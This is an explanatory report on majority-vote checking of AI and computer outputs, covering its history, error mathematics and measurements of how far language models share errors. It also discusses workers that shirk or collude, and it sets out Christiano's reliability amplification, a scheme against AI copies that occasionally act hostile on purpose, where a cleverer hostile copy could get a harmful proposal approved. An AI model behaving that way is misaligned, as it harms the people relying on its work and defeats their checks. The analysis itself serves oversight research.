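# Checking AI outputs by majority vote: how much it reduces error, and how payment rules change workers' incentives

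## What majority cross-checking is and where it came from

Majority cross-checking is a way to catch wrong answers when nobody has the right answer at hand. Several workers do the same task separately, and whoever assigned it accepts the answer most of them return. Engineers have applied it to computer circuits, astronomers to calculations on strangers' home computers, and developers of language models to the models' own output. Three workers cost about three times as much as one, so the method is worthwhile only if it removes enough error to justify the expense.

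A company that wants the total due from a scanned invoice might run the same language model on the scan three times. If two runs return 4,310 euros and one returns 4,810, the company books 4,310 without anyone reading the invoice. It is relying on the inference that a chance error in one run would be unlikely to produce exactly the same wrong figure in another. That inference fails if the runs share a cause of error. For example, if the true total is 4,810 but a crease in the paper makes the 8 look like a 3, two runs can misread it the same way and outvote the only correct one.

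In this report, a *worker* is whoever produces one of the compared answers, which can be a model instance (one run of a model), a person, or a computer that someone else runs. The *requester* hands out the task, counts the votes and pays the workers. Under a *majority vote*, the requester accepts the answer that more than half of the workers return. Under a *plurality vote*, the requester accepts the most frequent answer, even if fewer than half of the workers gave it. If two of five workers return the same answer and the other three each return a unique one, the requester accepts the shared answer under a plurality vote but accepts nothing under a majority vote.

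### The procedure

The job has five steps.

1. The requester assigns the same task to several workers, who do it apart from one another.
2. It collects their answers and finds replacements for workers who never reply.
3. It compares the answers and decides which of them count as the same.
4. It accepts the answer that has enough votes. If no answer has enough, it asks more workers or gives up.
5. It pays the workers, by a rule that they knew beforehand.

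*BOINC* (2019) describes a working version of majority cross-checking, used in the software platform behind many projects that run on volunteers' computers. The project's server sends each job to two unrelated computers and accepts the outputs if they agree. If they differ, it sends out a third copy and continues until enough copies agree or the number of copies reaches a limit. Volunteers whose results pass receive credit, a running score of the computing they have contributed. When a computer does not return its result, the server waits for the deadline and then sends a new copy to a different volunteer, according to *The Einstein@Home search for radio pulsars and PSR J2007+2722 discovery* (2013), an account of one such project.

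The pay rule at step five can matter even to a requester who cares only about accuracy, because workers who know the rule may take it into account when choosing the answers they submit at step two.

### Honest mistakes and shirking

SETI@home searched radio-telescope recordings for signals from other civilisations. The project's own account, *SETI@home* (2025), lists wrong results caused by hardware errors from overclocking and overheating, bugs in particular versions of the program, and volunteers who tampered with the system to get credit for jobs their computers had not done. The hardware errors and bugs led to honest mistakes, because the computer did the task but got it wrong. The tampering volunteers *shirked*, meaning that they returned a made-up answer without doing the task.

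Honest mistakes and shirking need different remedies. A vote corrects honest mistakes when correct answers outnumber wrong ones, which depends on the probability that workers err and that their errors coincide. Shirking depends on what the worker stands to gain, so adding another voter makes honest work more attractive only if the workers' pay depends in some way on the result of the vote.

For honest mistakes, the central idea is *independence*. Two workers err independently if knowing that one was wrong doesn't help the requester predict whether the other was. Keeping workers apart doesn't guarantee this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that voters who never influence one another may still share evidence, concepts and distractions, and that these common causes usually make their errors correlated. Three runs of one model on one invoice share the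 scan, the instructions and the model's training.

The central idea for understanding shirking is *equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no worker can gain by changing only their own. Suppose the company sends its invoice to three contractors, never checks their work, and pays only those whose figure matches the majority. If two of them read the invoice correctly, the third does best to read it too, provided the fee is worth the effort, because a made-up figure would be in the minority and earn nothing. Honest work by all three is therefore an equilibrium. But if two of them send in last month's total without opening the file, a contractor who reads the invoice does the extra work, ends up in the minority and goes unpaid. So copying last month's total is also an equilibrium, and the company sees three matching figures either way.

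The requester can tell these situations apart with an *audit*, which means checking the answers itself, at a cost, to see who was right. In the invoice case, an employee opens the file and reads the total. The requester need not audit every task, since even an occasional audit changes what a shirker can expect to earn. When it does not audit, it still has to decide whether to pay everyone, only the majority, or nobody.

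*Designing Mechanisms for Reliable Internet-based Computing* (Fernández Anta, Georgiou and Mosteiro, 2008) models workers who choose between computing an answer and fabricating one, and a requester who audits with some probability. It assumes that checking an answer takes less effort than producing it. An audit therefore exposes fabricated answers but does not necessarily supply the correct one, so if every worker has shirked, the requester still has no usable answer. For a volunteer project such as SETI@home, the best arrangement in the model is a single worker per task with a small chance of an audit and no vote. This result depends on the paper's explicit assumption that hardware and software never cause unintended errors. If a lone honest worker misreads a creased invoice, there is no other answer to compare with theirs. The result is best read as a claim about shirking, and a requester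 who also faces honest errors cannot apply it unchanged.

When the worker is an AI system, "pay" can mean either money or reward in training. Money goes to whoever runs the model, and an outside operator who bills for a large model but secretly runs a small one, or runs nothing, is shirking in the ordinary commercial sense. Reward is used in reinforcement learning, where a training program scores the model's answers and adjusts the model so that high-scoring kinds of answer become more frequent. The scoring rule acts as a pay rule because it determines which behaviour the training strengthens, even though the model receives no money and need not want anything. When the company in the example runs the model on its own machines, the three runs earn nothing for the invoice, and whatever incentive shaped them acted earlier, in training.

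In volunteer computing, credit can motivate people much as pay does. SETI@home published rankings of the volunteers who contributed the most computing power, and some of them bought powerful machines with several graphics processors just to run the program. The rankings also led others to fake results.

### Where the method came from

The mathematics goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, who in 1785 considered a group deciding by majority between two options, such as a jury choosing between guilty and innocent. If each member is right with the same probability, greater than one half, and the members err independently, then a larger group is more likely to be right than a smaller one, and the probability approaches certainty as the group grows. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry accepts the theorem but rejects near-certainty as a conclusion about real groups. Its reasoning applies to the creased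 invoice, because workers may be right on most invoices but mostly wrong on those with a crease through the decisive digit. In that case, a thousand runs would be more likely than three to settle on the wrong total.

John von Neumann applied voting to machine parts, rather than to people as Condorcet had, in lectures given in January 1952 and published in 1956. *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952) addresses how to build a dependable machine when every part sometimes fails. His basic answer was to feed the same input to several identical machines and take the result that most of them produce. The component that counts the votes, a three-input "majority organ", also fails with some probability, so he worked out what happens when such votes follow one another through a long computation. If the organ fails at least one time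 in six, the error rate drifts towards one half and the output becomes worthless. If it fails 8% of the time, the error rate can settle at about 10% in the most favourable arrangement.

For von Neumann, tripling the machinery at each stage was impractical because the number of parts roughly triples with every extra step in the chain, so ten steps would take about 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,000, parts. He instead used bundles of parallel lines carrying the same signal, with voting organs to correct errors. But the three output lines of one organ are always in the same state, so voting among them would only compare copies of the same result. His design therefore shuffles the lines between rounds of voting so that each organ receives statistically independent inputs.

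A decade later, Lyons and Vanderkulk (1962), in *The Use of Triple-Modular Redundancy to Improve Computer Reliability*, turned the idea into a design for computers in space and military service, where nobody can make repairs during operation. *Triple modular redundancy* means building each module three times and passing on the output that at least two of the copies agree on. In one of their examples, a computer has a 37% chance of completing its mission without a failure. Tripling that computer as a single block lowers the chance to about 31% by their formula, because two of the three unreliable machines now have to survive. Dividing it into about 60 modules and tripling each of them raises the chance to 95%, if the voting circuits never fail. With voting circuits that are 99.9% reliable, the same result takes 67 modules. Finer division keeps helping up to about 1,000 modules, after which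 the added voting circuits do more harm than good. Lyons and Vanderkulk concluded that redundancy makes a reliable system much more reliable but can make an unreliable one less reliable.

A relay has nothing to gain from a wrong output, so these designs didn't need a pay rule, but volunteer computing did. SETI@home started in May 1999 and reached about a million active participants at its peak, on machines that the project did not own and could not inspect. Voting among copies of a job now had to catch faked results as well as faulty ones, and granting credit only after the results agreed made the vote part of the workers' incentives.

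Crowdsourced labelling extended the scheme to paid strangers. A requester posts photographs on an online marketplace, pays several people a few cents apiece to label each one, and keeps the most common label. Workers have an incentive to click at random, because it takes only a second and may pay as much as looking carefully.

A single language model can supply all the votes. In *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) had a model write out its reasoning on each problem many times, with some randomness in its choice of words so that the attempts differed. They then took the most common final answer, a method they called *self-consistency*. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, Google's PaLM model solved 56.5% with a single attempt that always used the most likely next word. With a vote over 40 randomized attempts,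 it solved 74.4%. The method required no further training and no second model to judge the answers.

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the technique is still used. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) calls it the standard approach in competition mathematics and compares three rounds of one contest, the AI Mathematical Olympiad Progress Prize. The 2024 winner solved 29 of 50 problems with 48 attempts at each, and the 2025 winner solved 34 with 64 attempts and custom training. Nitarach's own entry in the 2026 round solved 42 in its best run with only eight attempts, using a strong model that he had not trained further. The problems changed from year to year, so the scores do not measure progress exactly, but they suggest that a stronger model can do better with far fewer votes.

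### What the method requires

A majority vote requires answers that can be compared. Wang and colleagues restricted self-consistency to problems whose final answer comes from a fixed set, and suggested that it could extend to free text if someone had a good test of whether two texts agree. Invoice totals are easy to compare once the requester has decided that "4310" and "€4,310.00" are the same answer. Written summaries of the invoice are harder to compare, because three summaries could all be accurate and still differ from one another. Numerical results can also differ slightly because processors round differently, so SETI@home treated two results as matching if their frequencies were within 0.1 hertz and their signal powers within 1%.

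According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, every jury theorem also requires that the decision be correct or incorrect by some standard outside the vote. A majority of workers can help establish what an invoice says. If they are asked whether the supplier's logo looks friendly, the majority answer reflects a common taste, and adding voters will not make it more correct.

Finally, careful workers should tend to agree on that right answer, while wrong answers vary. Wang and colleagues hypothesized that reasoning works this way, with sound arguments reaching the same answer by different routes and faulty ones agreeing less often. Where this holds, the vote can succeed even with poor workers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a model that is right only 30% of the time. Out of ten attempts, about three return the correct total, and if the other seven each return a different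 figure, a plurality vote finds the correct one. Wrong answers to a yes-or-no question can't vary in this way, because only one wrong answer is possible. The modules that Lyons and Vanderkulk studied had two-valued outputs, which is why tripling them brings no gain when a single module works less than half the time.

Shirkers can defeat this condition by settling on one made-up answer. Secretly agreeing on it is *collusion*, and Fernández Anta and his co-authors model the worst case, in which all shirkers return the same wrong result. Shirkers can also match without agreeing. *BOINC* mentions programs that test whether a number is prime, which return the same answer for most inputs. A volunteer who always sends that answer will match the other workers on most jobs and collect the credit without computing anything. *BOINC* recommends making the program return some extra output that depends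 on the intermediate steps. For an invoice, the requester can ask for the line items along with the total, since a worker who never opened the file would have trouble inventing them.

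## How much a vote reduces error when workers err independently

If three workers each answer a yes-or-no question wrongly one time in ten, and their errors have nothing to do with one another, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. The figure comes from counting the ways in which the vote can fail. Suppose that every worker is wrong with the same probability *e*. All three err with probability e³. Exactly two err with probability 3e²(1 − e), because any one of the three can be the worker who is right. The majority's error is the sum of the two:

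e³ + 3e²(1 − e) = 3e² − 2e³

The same count works for any odd number of workers, *n*. The majority is wrong when at least (n + 1)/2 workers are wrong, so its error is

Σ C(n, k) · e<sup>k</sup> · (1 − e)<sup>n − k</sup>

where k runs from (n + 1)/2 to n, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k workers out of n. This binomial formula gives the following error rates.

| Error of one worker | 3 workers | 5 workers | 7 workers | 9 workers |
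|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.86% | 0.27% | 0.09% |
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 12.6% | 9.9% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% | 73.3% |

Voting reduces error by a larger factor when the workers are already accurate. With three workers and small e, the majority's error rate is about 3e², so workers who err a tenth as often produce a wrong majority about a hundredth as often. At e = 0.01, the majority of three is wrong on about 0.03% of tasks. At e = 0.3, the requester has to pay nine workers to get the error down to 9.9%, which is only slightly better than one worker who errs 10% of the time.

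Adding a fourth worker to three does not reduce error if the requester settles ties by tossing a coin. The fourth vote matters only when it turns a 2–1 result into a tie, and in those cases the 2–1 result is as likely to have been right as wrong.

### Unanimous and split votes

The 2.8% error rate is an average over unanimous and split votes, and nearly all the errors occur in the split votes. Three workers with e = 0.1 agree on 73% of tasks, and when they agree they are wrong about once in 730 times. They split two to one on the other 27%, where the majority is wrong 10% of the time, the same as a single worker.

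More generally, if the majority leads by d votes, it is right with probability 1/(1 + (e/(1 − e))<sup>d</sup>). The total number of votes doesn't affect this probability, because each vote for one answer cancels a vote for the other. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) considers someone who asks 14 AI models one question, when each model is right 70% of the time. Before the votes are counted, the majority has a 93.8% chance of being right. If the count is 8–6, the chance drops to 84.5%, the same as if the person had asked only two models and they had agreed.

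Some disagreement is normal even in a very reliable group. If 20 independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right in more than 99.999% of cases, but Sasahara and colleagues calculate that at least two advisers will dissent about 61% of the time.

### Condorcet's theorem and its reversal

In the first two rows of the table, the majority grows more reliable at every step, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. Two workers added to a group that has already voted can change the result only if the vote was one apart and both side with the minority. They are (1 − e)/e times as likely to correct a wrong result as to overturn a right one, or nine times as likely at e = 0.1. The theorem's other conclusion, that the majority approaches certainty, follows from the law of large numbers, because the share of right votes in a very large group settles close to 1 − e, which is above one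 half.

When e exceeds one half, the same reasoning shows that each extra pair of workers makes the majority less accurate. At e = 0.6, there are only two rescues for every three spoilings, and the last row of the table shows the result. If the requester knew it had such a question, it could accept the minority's answer and, with nine workers, be right 73.3% of the time. However, it usually doesn't know which questions these are.

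The formula uses the error rate on the particular task, so a worker's average error rate isn't enough. Suppose that workers err 2% of the time on clean invoices and 82% of the time on creased ones, and that one invoice in ten has a crease. Their average error is 10%, for which the table gives an error after voting of 2.8% with three workers and 0.09% with nine. The actual figures are 9.3% and 9.9%. With nine workers, voting removes almost every error on the clean invoices but also almost every right answer on the creased ones, and the two effects nearly cancel.

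The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a tension between the theorem's two premises, that workers err independently and that each is right more than half the time. Independence is plausible only if we hold fixed everything the workers share, such as the scan and its crease, but then the accuracy premise fails on the creased invoices.

This pattern also appears in practice. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had six language models judge whether a coding agent's work met a written requirement, and ran each model nine times on every item. One of them, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, was wrong in most of its runs on 19.8% of the items. On those items it was right 10.5% of the time with one vote, 6.5% with three and 2.4% with seven. (The figure for nine votes was necessarily zero, because the same nine runs were used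 to select these items.) Its overall score rose by 0.6 points with three votes but had fallen by 3.6 points with nine. The other five models gained between 0.6 and 4.0 points with nine votes. The comparison used only a fifth of the test items, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

### More than two possible answers

When a task has many possible wrong answers, as an invoice total does, a vote can help even if each worker is usually wrong. In *Reliability of Voting in Fault-Tolerant Software Systems for Small Output Spaces*, McAllister, Sun and Vouk (1987) studied votes among independently written versions of a program. They proved that if a task has r possible answers and the wrong ones are all equally likely, extra workers help under a plurality vote as long as each worker is right with probability above 1/r. With four possible answers, for example, extra workers help even if each is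 right only 26% of the time.

If five workers each read the total correctly 40% of the time and no two wrong readings ever match, the right total wins a plurality vote whenever at least two workers find it. The probability of this is 1 − 0.6⁵ − 5 × 0.4 × 0.6⁴, or 66.3%. Otherwise all five answers differ and no answer wins, so the requester never accepts a wrong total. A majority vote would require at least three workers to find the right total, which happens only 31.7% of the time.

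Now suppose the invoice has a crease. Each worker still has a 40% chance of correctly reading 4,810, but now has a 50% chance of reading 4,310, and the remaining 10% is spread over other totals as before. The correct total wins a five-worker vote only 34.3% of the time, less often than one worker alone would be right. The wrong total, 4,310, wins 53.3% of the time, and the rest are ties.

In the second case, adding workers makes the vote less likely to be right. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) shows that if the right answer has probability p and some wrong answer has a higher probability q, a plurality of N samples picks the right one with probability at most exp(−N(√q − √p)²). For the creased invoice and 1,000 workers, this bound is less than 0.4%. When the right answer is the most likely, a similar bound shows that the plurality's chance of being right approaches 1 as N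 grows. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves the same limits with the law of large numbers. It also shows that if one right and one wrong answer are equally likely, the chance that the right one gets more votes approaches one half.

The number of possible answers matters less than how errors are spread among the wrong ones. McAllister and colleagues simulated five workers with 95% accuracy choosing among eleven possible answers, but made 99.91% of the errors fall on the same wrong answer. Plurality voting was then right 99.884% of the time, the same as a majority vote on a task with only two possible answers.

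A long list of possible answers can also scatter the votes of workers who are nearly right. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) reports a test with 20 voters on 1,500 clinical cases and more than 100 possible diseases. Majority voting improved on the best single model by only 1.8 percentage points. The paper attributes the small gain to the difficulty of getting more than half of the voters to agree on one diagnosis when the evidence is poor. A plurality vote would not require more than half, but the right diagnosis would still have to get more votes than any other.

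### Workers of unequal accuracy

So far every worker has had the same error rate. Suppose instead that, on a yes-or-no question, one worker is right 95% of the time and two others only 70% of the time. Their majority is right 88.9% of the time, so the requester would do better to ask the strong worker alone.

The two weak workers affect the result only when they agree with each other, since otherwise the strong worker has the deciding vote. When they agree, they are right 84.5% of the time, by the formula for a lead of two votes. Adding them to the vote therefore reduces error only if the strong worker is right less than 84.5% of the time. If the two weaker workers were each right 90% of the time, the threshold would be 98.8%, and adding their votes to the 95% worker's would reduce error.

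McAllister and colleagues give an example with five workers whose accuracies range from 35.7% to 81.9%. On a task with four possible answers, a majority vote is right 73.5% of the time, well below the best worker's accuracy. A plurality vote is right 85.1% of the time, slightly more often than the best worker, because the errors are spread over three wrong answers.

Removing a weak worker doesn't always help. In another of their examples, five workers have accuracies between 87.7% and 99.999%, and the majority is right 99.95% of the time. Dropping the least accurate worker lowers this to 99.64%, because a majority now requires three of the remaining four. Dropping the two least accurate raises it to 99.98%, which is still below the best worker's 99.999%.

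If three workers err independently at rates a, b and c, their majority vote errs at rate ab + ac + bc − 2abc, a formula von Neumann gives in *Probabilistic Logics*. Real groups often do much worse than this. *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combines three AI classifiers that sort speakers at city council meetings, with accuracies of 84.7%, 86.7% and 85.2%. If their errors were independent, their majority vote would be about 94.3% accurate, but it was only 87.7% accurate. All three classifiers used the same underlying model, so they shared some of their errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), a study of small language models as judges, the best of ten three-judge panels scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points more than the best single judge, again because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. The workers in both studies were about equally accurate, and the formula predicts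 a clear gain from voting in that case.

### When the vote-counter fails

The formulas also assume that the requester counts correctly. A program that treats "4310" and "€4,310.00" as different answers can turn a correct majority into a wrong result. Suppose that the counter reverses the outcome of a two-answer vote with probability c. The final answer is then wrong if the majority is wrong and the counter works, or if the majority is right and the counter fails. For three workers the total error is

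c + (1 − 2c)(3e² − 2e³)

When three workers each err 10% of the time (e = 0.1), their majority vote is wrong 2.8% of the time if the votes are counted correctly. If the counter fails 1% of the time, the error rises to 3.7%. If it fails 8% of the time, the error is 10.4%, slightly worse than a single worker's 10%.

The limit of one in six that von Neumann found for his three-input majority gates comes from the same formula. When workers' error is just below one half, a perfect vote of three multiplies their small advantage over a coin toss by 1.5. A counter that fails with probability c multiplies that advantage by 1 − 2c, which is two thirds when c is 1/6, so the gain and the loss cancel. For more accurate workers, the vote stops helping at a lower c, as the 8% example shows. When c is 1/6 or above, the vote is no improvement on any worker who is right more than half the time.

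Von Neumann proved that a machine made of such gates can compute dependably if each gate fails less than 0.73% of the time. "Dependably" here means only that the output is more likely to be right than wrong by some fixed margin. Whether a better design could tolerate failure rates up to 1/6 or beyond remained open for decades. *On the Maximum Tolerable Noise of k-Input Gates for Reliable Computation* (Evans and Schulman, 2003) recounts that Hajek and Weller settled the question in 1991 for circuits in which each gate feeds only one other. They showed that such circuits, built from three-input gates, can compute dependably if and only if the failure rate is below 1/6. Evans and Schulman extended the result to gates with any odd number of inputs. The limit rises to about 23% for five inputs and 30% for nine.

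Adding workers cannot make the final answer more reliable than the last component that handles it. If the last count goes wrong once in a hundred tasks, the error rate stays at 1% or more. Lyons and Vanderkulk protected the counts inside a computer by tripling the voting circuits as well as the modules, so that one failed circuit did no more damage than one failed module. In their model, reliability is highest when each module is about as likely to fail as the circuit that votes on its inputs, which takes about six times the original hardware. The coarser design that brought their example computer to 95% reliability takes only 3.2 times the original.

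### Reliability amplification

In 2016, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed applying the idea to AI systems that might occasionally behave badly on purpose. He started from a plan to build a stronger AI system by having many copies of a weaker one work together. If one bad copy can ruin the joint result, ten copies that each go bad 1% of the time produce a bad result almost 10% of the time. A step called *reliability amplification* brings this probability back down before the next round of strengthening.

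In Christiano's scheme, each worker is hostile with probability e and otherwise well-behaved. Three workers discuss what to do, and each proposes an action. They then vote by approval, each endorsing as many proposals as they like, and the scheme picks at random among the most endorsed. The scheme fails if at least two of the three are hostile, which happens with probability 3e² − 2e³, or about 0.03% when e is 1%. Exactly one is hostile about 3% of the time. If the two well-behaved workers can always recognise each other's proposals, they outvote the hostile one, and the failure rate drops from e to the order of e². If they can't tell good proposals from bad ones, the random choice picks the hostile proposal a third of the time, and the failure rate returns to roughly e. Christiano expected a result between these extremes, with repeated rounds adding up to a large reduction.

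Plain redundant computation is easier because all working machines return the same output, whereas good workers may propose different good actions. In Christiano's example, a task has 99 good answers and one bad one, and workers choose among them at random. If those with good answers have no way to agree on one, the error stays at 1% however many workers vote. In a task with several steps, the winning first step may belong to a plan that only its author understands. The other workers could not take over if that author later failed, so the group has to work out a shared plan as it goes. The scheme also needs workers of similar ability, since a much cleverer hostile worker could propose something harmful that the other two would approve. Arguing over proposals also takes time away from the task.

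A further objection concerns the last row of the table. The drop from e to e² requires a small chance of failure on every input. If each worker fails 80% of the time on some input, a vote of three raises the failure rate on that input to 89.6%. Christiano's wider plan leaves such inputs to a separate step, security amplification, while reliability amplification deals with workers that behave badly at random, whatever the input. It is unclear why an AI system would fail at random. If something in the input triggers the bad behaviour, all three workers receive it.

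## Measuring how far workers share their errors

The binomial formula assumes that workers' errors are independent. A requester can't check this from the votes alone, so it has to give the workers some tasks whose answers it already knows.

### From a labelled sample to an effective number of votes

The measurement takes four steps.

1. The requester draws a sample of its ordinary tasks and establishes the right answer to each without using the workers.
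2. Every worker does every task, and the requester records a 1 for each wrong answer and a 0 for each right one.
3. For each pair of workers, it computes the correlation between their two columns of ones and zeros.
4. It averages these correlations to get the *error correlation*, ρ, and calculates n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of workers.

If two workers err at rates a and b, and both are wrong on a share c of the tasks, their correlation is

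(c − ab) / √(a(1 − a) · b(1 − b))

Suppose two workers each misread 100 invoices out of 1,000. If their errors are unrelated, they will both be wrong on about 10 invoices, and the correlation between their errors is 0. If they are both wrong on 55, the correlation is (0.055 − 0.01)/0.09, or 0.5. If they misread the same 100, it is 1.

The last step calculates the *effective number of votes*, using a formula from survey sampling. Among n independent workers with error rate e, the share of wrong votes has a variance of e(1 − e)/n. If the errors of every pair of workers have correlation ρ, this variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. Dividing n by this factor gives the number of independent workers whose share of wrong votes would have the same variance. For nine workers with ρ = 0.391, this is 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. Adding workers with the same correlation can never raise the effective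 number above 1/0.391, or about 2.56.

Wrong labels can badly distort the measurement. Suppose nine workers err independently on 10% of yes-or-no questions, but 5% of the requester's labels are wrong. On a mislabelled question, the requester marks every correct answer wrong, so nearly all the workers usually appear to err together. The measured correlation is then about 0.25 instead of 0, and the nine workers appear to be worth only three independent workers.

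Labels from another model can cause the opposite error. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) graded models against another model's answers. This overstated the accuracy of weaker models, because a wrong answer counted as right whenever the grading model had made the same mistake. A requester that labels its sample this way will miss many of the shared errors it is trying to count.

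### Why the vote stops improving

The effective number describes how much the vote share varies, which doesn't determine how often the majority is wrong. Suppose that each worker is wrong 80% of the time on a misleading tenth of the tasks and 5% of the time on the rest. Within each kind of task, the workers err independently. Over all tasks together, their errors have a correlation of 0.46 because the same tasks mislead everyone.

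| Workers | Effective number of votes | Error of the vote | Error of independent workers with the same average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 1.56 | 9.6% | 4.3% |
| 5 | 1.75 | 9.5% | 1.6% |
| 7 | 1.85 | 9.7% | 0.6% |
| No limit | 2.16 | 10% | 0% |

As with the creased invoices, the vote removes errors on the easy tasks but adds them on the misleading ones. With three workers, errors on the easy tasks fall from 4.5% of all tasks to about 0.7%, while errors on the misleading ones rise from 8% to 9%. After five workers, almost no errors are left to remove on the easy tasks, so the total starts to rise again. The effective number keeps growing, so a requester who looked only at that column would conclude that seven workers are better than five.

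A theorem in *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) shows that as the group of workers grows, the majority vote's error over many tasks tends to the share of tasks on which a worker is more likely to be wrong than right. The theorem holds fixed everything the workers share on a given task, so their remaining differences are due to independent chance and Condorcet's reasoning applies to each task separately. As the group grows, the majority ends up right on tasks where each worker errs less than half the time and wrong on tasks where each errs more than half the time. The theorem excludes tasks on which the probability of error is exactly one half. In the example, a worker is more likely to be wrong than right on one task in ten, so no number of workers can bring the error much below 10%.

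The theorem fits repeated runs of one model especially well, because the runs differ only in their random choice of words. A requester can estimate the floor directly by running the model several times on each labelled task and finding the share of tasks it usually gets wrong. By this measure, the floor for GPT-OSS-120B in the test by Peng and colleagues is about a fifth.

Correlation creates a floor only if it pushes workers past one half. Take two groups whose members are each wrong 20% of the time:

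- In the first group, workers err 40% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the rest.
- In the second, they err 80% of the time on a tenth of the tasks and about 13.3% of the time on the others.

Both groups have an error correlation of exactly 0.25, so nine workers in either group count as three independent votes. With nine workers, the majority is wrong 13.3% of the time in the first group and 10.1% in the second. With 101 workers, the first group's error falls to about 1%, while the second's is still 10%. The first requester should therefore buy more votes if they are cheap enough, and the second should stop. The effective number of votes can't distinguish these cases because it is the same for both groups.

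Shared causes of error also make unanimous votes less trustworthy. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models*, Krishnamaneni (2026) calculates error rates for votes by nine workers who each normally err on 20% of two-answer questions. If their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 1.96% of the time, and about one in 262,000 unanimous votes is wrong. Krishnamaneni then adds a shared failure, such as a false document that all nine consult, which affects 10% of cases and raises each worker's error rate to 80% in those cases. The majority's error rate rises to 11.57%, and 10% of unanimous votes are wrong.

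If the shared failure raises each worker's error to 90% instead, unanimous votes are wrong 24.28% of the time, twice as often as votes in general. Workers agree more often when misled than when working normally, because each is 90% likely to give the wrong answer in the first case but only 80% likely to give the right one in the second. The error rates are assumed, so this calculation shows only that unanimous votes can be less reliable than votes in general. To know whether this happens with its own workers, a requester would need unanimous cases with known correct answers.

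### Twenty-seven programs

Software engineers argued about shared errors long before language models. McAllister and colleagues analysed voting among separately written versions of a program, a method known as *N-version programming*. Its proponents expected very high reliability, largely because they hoped that programmers who worked apart would make different mistakes.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two American universities, working independently, wrote 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether an imaginary anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. Knight and Leveson ran all the versions on a million test inputs. Most versions failed very rarely, but two or more failed together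 on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed together on two inputs. Independent errors would have coincided far less often, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Their result started a long dispute. Algirdas Avižienis, the leading advocate of N-version programming, and others objected that the experiment had not followed the development rules meant to keep the versions different. Knight and Leveson published a reply in 1990. They had claimed only that nobody could calculate the benefit of voting among versions by assuming independence, not that voting was useless. The objection gives some reason not to apply their figures to better-run projects, but it doesn't justify assuming independence, because an advocate of the method would still have to measure how often carefully separated versions fail together.

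### Nine language models worth about two votes

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured error correlation among nine language models from seven model families. Each model answered 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In MNLI and SNLI, the model decides whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. In AlphaNLI, it chooses between two hypotheses. Kohli repeated the test on RewardBench, where the model picks the better of two responses and each item has a fixed right answer.

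| Dataset | Error correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of the vote | Best single model | Predicted for independent models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

On the first three datasets, the vote's accuracy was 22.0, 14.0 and 7.6 percentage points below the prediction for independent models. The vote beat the best single model only on MNLI, by 0.2 points. RewardBench had the smallest shortfall, 6.8 points, even though its effective number was the lowest, because the models were individually more accurate there.

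The estimate settled after 200 to 300 items, and rewording the instructions or adding randomness to the models' output hardly changed it. Asking the models to reason step by step on MNLI raised the correlation to 0.456, and the vote's accuracy dropped to 69.2%. Kohli tried more complex ways of combining the votes, but the stable ones recovered at most 11% of the shortfall.

To predict how independent models would do, Kohli sorted the items into three levels of difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed about them, recorded how often each model gave each answer at each level, and then drew each model's vote separately at random from those frequencies. The prediction therefore allows for items that people find hard, and on MNLI this kind of difficulty explained only 6.8% of the shortfall. But some items may be easy for people and hard for every model, and human disagreement can't identify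 them. Such items could account for much of the apparent correlation beyond difficulty, though this makes no difference to the requester because the vote fails either way.

All nine models gave the same answer on 319 of the MNLI items, and that answer was right 90.9% of the time. Kohli predicted an error rate of about 0.02% on such items if the models were independent, but the actual rate was 9.1%. A requester who treated unanimous answers as certain would have accepted 29 wrong ones. Unanimity was still a useful signal, because the vote was right only 63.1% of the time when the models disagreed. Krishnamaneni found that this pattern could reverse, but it did not here.

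On the three language datasets, the "right" answer is the one that 100 human annotators chose most often, so some of the models' errors are open to question. On 51 MNLI items, all nine models were wrong. Of these items, 36 came from the third of the dataset on which annotators disagreed most, and on 22 no answer had the support of half the annotators. On average, 35.3% of the annotators had chosen the answer that the models favoured. Where several readings are defensible, a disputed label can create false correlation between the models' errors, just as a wrong label does.

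Disputed labels don't seem to be the main cause, though. On the 179 MNLI items where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 votes, and on RewardBench, which has fixed answers, they were worth 1.99. The finding that these models share most of their errors looks sound. The 22-point shortfall is harder to apply to other work. For tasks with a definite answer, such as reading an invoice, RewardBench's 6.8 points is probably the better guide. Kohli also estimates that ten human annotators are worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes, but that comparison favours the humans because their own votes define the right answer.

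### Whether wrong models give the same wrong answer

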